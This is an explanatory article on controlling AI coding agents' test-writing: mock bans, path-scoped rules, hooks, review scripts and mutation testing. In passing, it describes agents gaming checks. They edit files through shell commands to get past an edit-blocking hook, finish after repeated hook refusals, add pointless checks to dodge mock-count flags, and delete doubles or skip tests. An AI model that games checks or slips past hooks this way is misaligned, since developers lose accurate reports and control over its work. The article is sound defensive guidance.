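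A network block can also conflict with a blanket ban. pytest-test-categories' *Network Isolation for Hermetic Tests* describes a similar plugin that stops small tests from using the network. Its error message lists three remedies: mock the call, supply a fake client, or put the test in a larger category. Draft 1 forbids the first two, so the agent is left with the third, which might let the live call through.

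Live tests need their own folder and command, so that running the ordinary tests never starts them:

```text
pytest tests/unit      # agents and developers, after every change
pytest tests/live      # a scheduled job with a sandbox key, once a day
```

This keeps paid or slow calls out of the agent's loop and still detects changes in Stripe's replies within a day. It is weak protection by itself, because an agent that can run the first command can also run the second. Only the scheduled job should therefore have the sandbox key.

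The instruction file should state the everyday test command in full. In Vincent's tests, when a task mentioned one test file, agents ran only that file in 11 of 12 runs and missed a failure in the file next to it.

### Rules for test files

Claude Code can load a rule only when the agent works with certain files. The developer puts the rule in a separate file that starts with the paths it covers:

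```text
---
paths:
  - "tests/**/*.py"
---
```

*Teaching the Agent Our Craft* (Haldeman, 2026) describes a two-person team that used such rules to build a health app. An agent writing a test for a web page saw the conventions for those tests, while an agent working on the server didn't have to read them. Haldeman credits the rules with making first drafts match the team's style but gives no measurements.

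Draft 4 would have to be split between two files. The paragraph on product code belongs in the main file, because an agent that edits only `PaymentClient` may never open a test. The rest can go in the file for tests. However, Anthropic says that these rules load when Claude reads a matching file, not every time it uses a tool, so an agent that writes a new test without first opening an old one might not see the rule.

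OpenAI's Codex can take extra instructions from a particular folder. In *The Agent Testing Quality Playbook*, Vaughan gives a sample for a payments folder that requires the fake in `tests/payments/gateway_fake.py` and real test databases, and forbids stubs for the product's own payment logic. These instructions leave the agent little to interpret. His general table is looser. It recommends an in-memory fake for any database, which would miss faulty queries that a real database would catch.

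Haldeman's team also enforced a boundary with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. A separate agent writes the tests from a description of the behaviour, before the code exists. Whenever this agent tries to edit a file outside the test folders, the hook blocks the edit and returns the reason. This stops the agent from adding a `TESTING` switch to `PaymentClient`. However, the hook in the article checks only the two editing tools, so the agent can still change files through shell commands. The hook also doesn't restrict the main agent.

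Running a new test before the code exists is a useful check if someone looks at why it fails. The hollow sign-up test would fail at first only because `sign_up` was missing. Vincent's skill therefore requires that the test "fails (not errors)". Once an empty `sign_up` exists, the hollow test passes immediately, which shows that it doesn't test what `sign_up` does.

### Checks that flag new doubles

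A script can search each proposed change for new doubles by name, as Hora and Robbes did. It can't judge whether they are justified, so it should ask for a review rather than reject the change. Vaughan's *The Over-Mocking Problem* requires every mock to have a comment explaining why the real dependency won't do, which would help the reviewer. Hora and Robbes similarly suggest that instruction files give the rationale for each type of double.

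Counting mocks is a poor substitute for reading the tests. One of Vaughan's scripts warns when a file averages more than three mocks per test, searching for `@patch`, `MagicMock` and `mock.`, among other things. The hollow sign-up test uses `Mock()` and the price test uses `with patch(...)`, so the script would count no mocks in either. A script in Vaughan's other article flags more than one mock for every two checks. It would flag a sound test with one double and one check, and an agent could avoid the flag by adding pointless checks.

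A more useful script would also flag deleted doubles, newly skipped tests, `enable_socket` markers, and doubles outside the folder where the project keeps them. Unlike a search for new mocks, it would catch an agent that removed `FakeCards` to comply with a ban.

The final check should run on the server that accepts changes, where the agent can't get past it by repeatedly trying to finish. Claude Code can run a script whenever the agent tries to finish and send it back to work if the script fails, but Anthropic notes that the software lets the agent finish after eight refusals in a row.

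Anthropic also suggests having a second agent review the work, seeing only the change and the criteria. With draft 4 as the criteria, the reviewer could at least ask which fault each test would catch. But a reviewer told to find gaps usually reports some even when the work is sound, so its findings should be limited, for example to those that affect correctness.

### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures whether the tests fail when the program is broken, which is mostly what developers who ban mocks care about. A tool makes one small change to the product's code, runs the tests, undoes the change and tries another. If no test fails, the change has "survived". For example, the tool in CS SYD's *Announcing Mutation Testing in Haskell* (2026) takes a function that checks whether an amount of money is more than zero and makes it check for less than zero instead.

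For the sign-up page, the tool would delete the line that saves the customer, and the hollow test would still pass. For `renew`, it might replace the idempotency key with a different value on each attempt. The timeout test would then fail because there would be two charges. The method can therefore distinguish a hollow test from a sound one even though both use doubles.

Floyd, in *Your Tests Pass. So What?*, planted 105 faults in an 822-line file that had 21 passing tests. The tests noticed 38:

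score = faults noticed ÷ faults planted = 38 ÷ 105 ≈ 36%

One of the 67 surviving mutants was on a line that the tests ran every time, so coverage would have counted that line as tested. *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports a more serious case, in which mutation testing exposed a flaw in the Arkis protocol that coverage had missed and that would have let attackers drain its funds.

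The main drawback of a mutation scan is the time it takes. Protea's *Mutation Testing* describes a scan that planted 227 faults in one 286-line module. At about three seconds per fault, the scan takes 11 minutes. With more thorough tests, which take 12 seconds per fault, it takes 45 minutes. Protea therefore scans only the modules that a change touches. Vaughan's sample hook starts a scan whenever the agent runs its tests and stops it after 90 seconds, which would cover about 30 of those 227 faults at the faster rate. Scanning nightly or before merging is more realistic.

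Some surviving faults don't matter, such as CS SYD's example of a deleted line that only writes a debugging note. CS SYD lets developers turn the tool off for such code, but an agent could abuse that setting as easily as it could skip a test.

A high mutation score doesn't prove that the tests are good either. The test that checked whether a program called its quicksort method would fail if somebody deleted the call, but it would pass even if the method left the numbers out of order. Mutation testing also doesn't reveal an unrealistic double, because it plants faults only in the product's code. No fault planted in `renew` would reveal that `FakeCards` keeps keys for longer than Stripe does. Only contract tests or the daily sandbox run can reveal that.

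Mutation testing also works badly without doubles. Suppose one of the tests charged $30 to a live card. A scan of 227 faults could run it 227 times:

227 × $30 = $6,810

Some of those runs would use a program with a deliberately broken payment function, so a team that bans every double loses the best tool for checking whether its tests are any good, at least for payments.

A reviewer can empty the function under test and run its tests, which takes a minute and catches the worst ones, those that still pass. Vincent's skill has the agent think through likely faults instead, such as a wrong branch or an empty return value. This requires no test run, but it relies on the same judgement that produced the test.

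### When a short ban costs little

A defender of the absolute ban could fairly object that these measures are much more complicated than the three words they replace, and some teams hardly need them. If a project already has a test database, a local mail server and a payment fake, an agent has little reason to create another double, and "never mock" mostly stops it from creating bad ones. Browser Use's rule seems to work roughly this way, since the project has a local web server and a ready-made stand-in for the model.

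The ban causes few problems only under certain conditions. The existing doubles must cover every dependency that is dangerous, paid or unpredictable, including the clock. They must be able to simulate failures on request, or the agent can't test how the code handles a lost reply. The agent must understand that the ban doesn't apply to these doubles, which is more likely if many existing tests use them and no double has "mock" in its name. The agent must also have no live keys, so that a misunderstanding leads to a failed test and not a charge to a customer. When the service gains a dependency, somebody else must build the new double, because the ban prevents the agent from doing so.

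Shore's "off" switches in the product's own code satisfy most of these conditions without separate doubles.

Where the conditions hold, the team can remove most of the ban's ambiguity with 20 more words and still let a script enforce it:

```text
Never create a mock, stub or fake. Use the ones in tests/doubles and the
test database. If you need another, stop and ask.
```

This rule suits a developer who is around to answer. For an agent that works overnight, the last sentence should tell it to carry on with the other tests and report the missing double. The rule also doesn't cover invented data in the product, so it needs draft 4's first paragraph alongside it. Anyone who copies the rule to another project should copy the folder of doubles too, because the first sentence alone would ban `FakeCards` there before anyone has written it.
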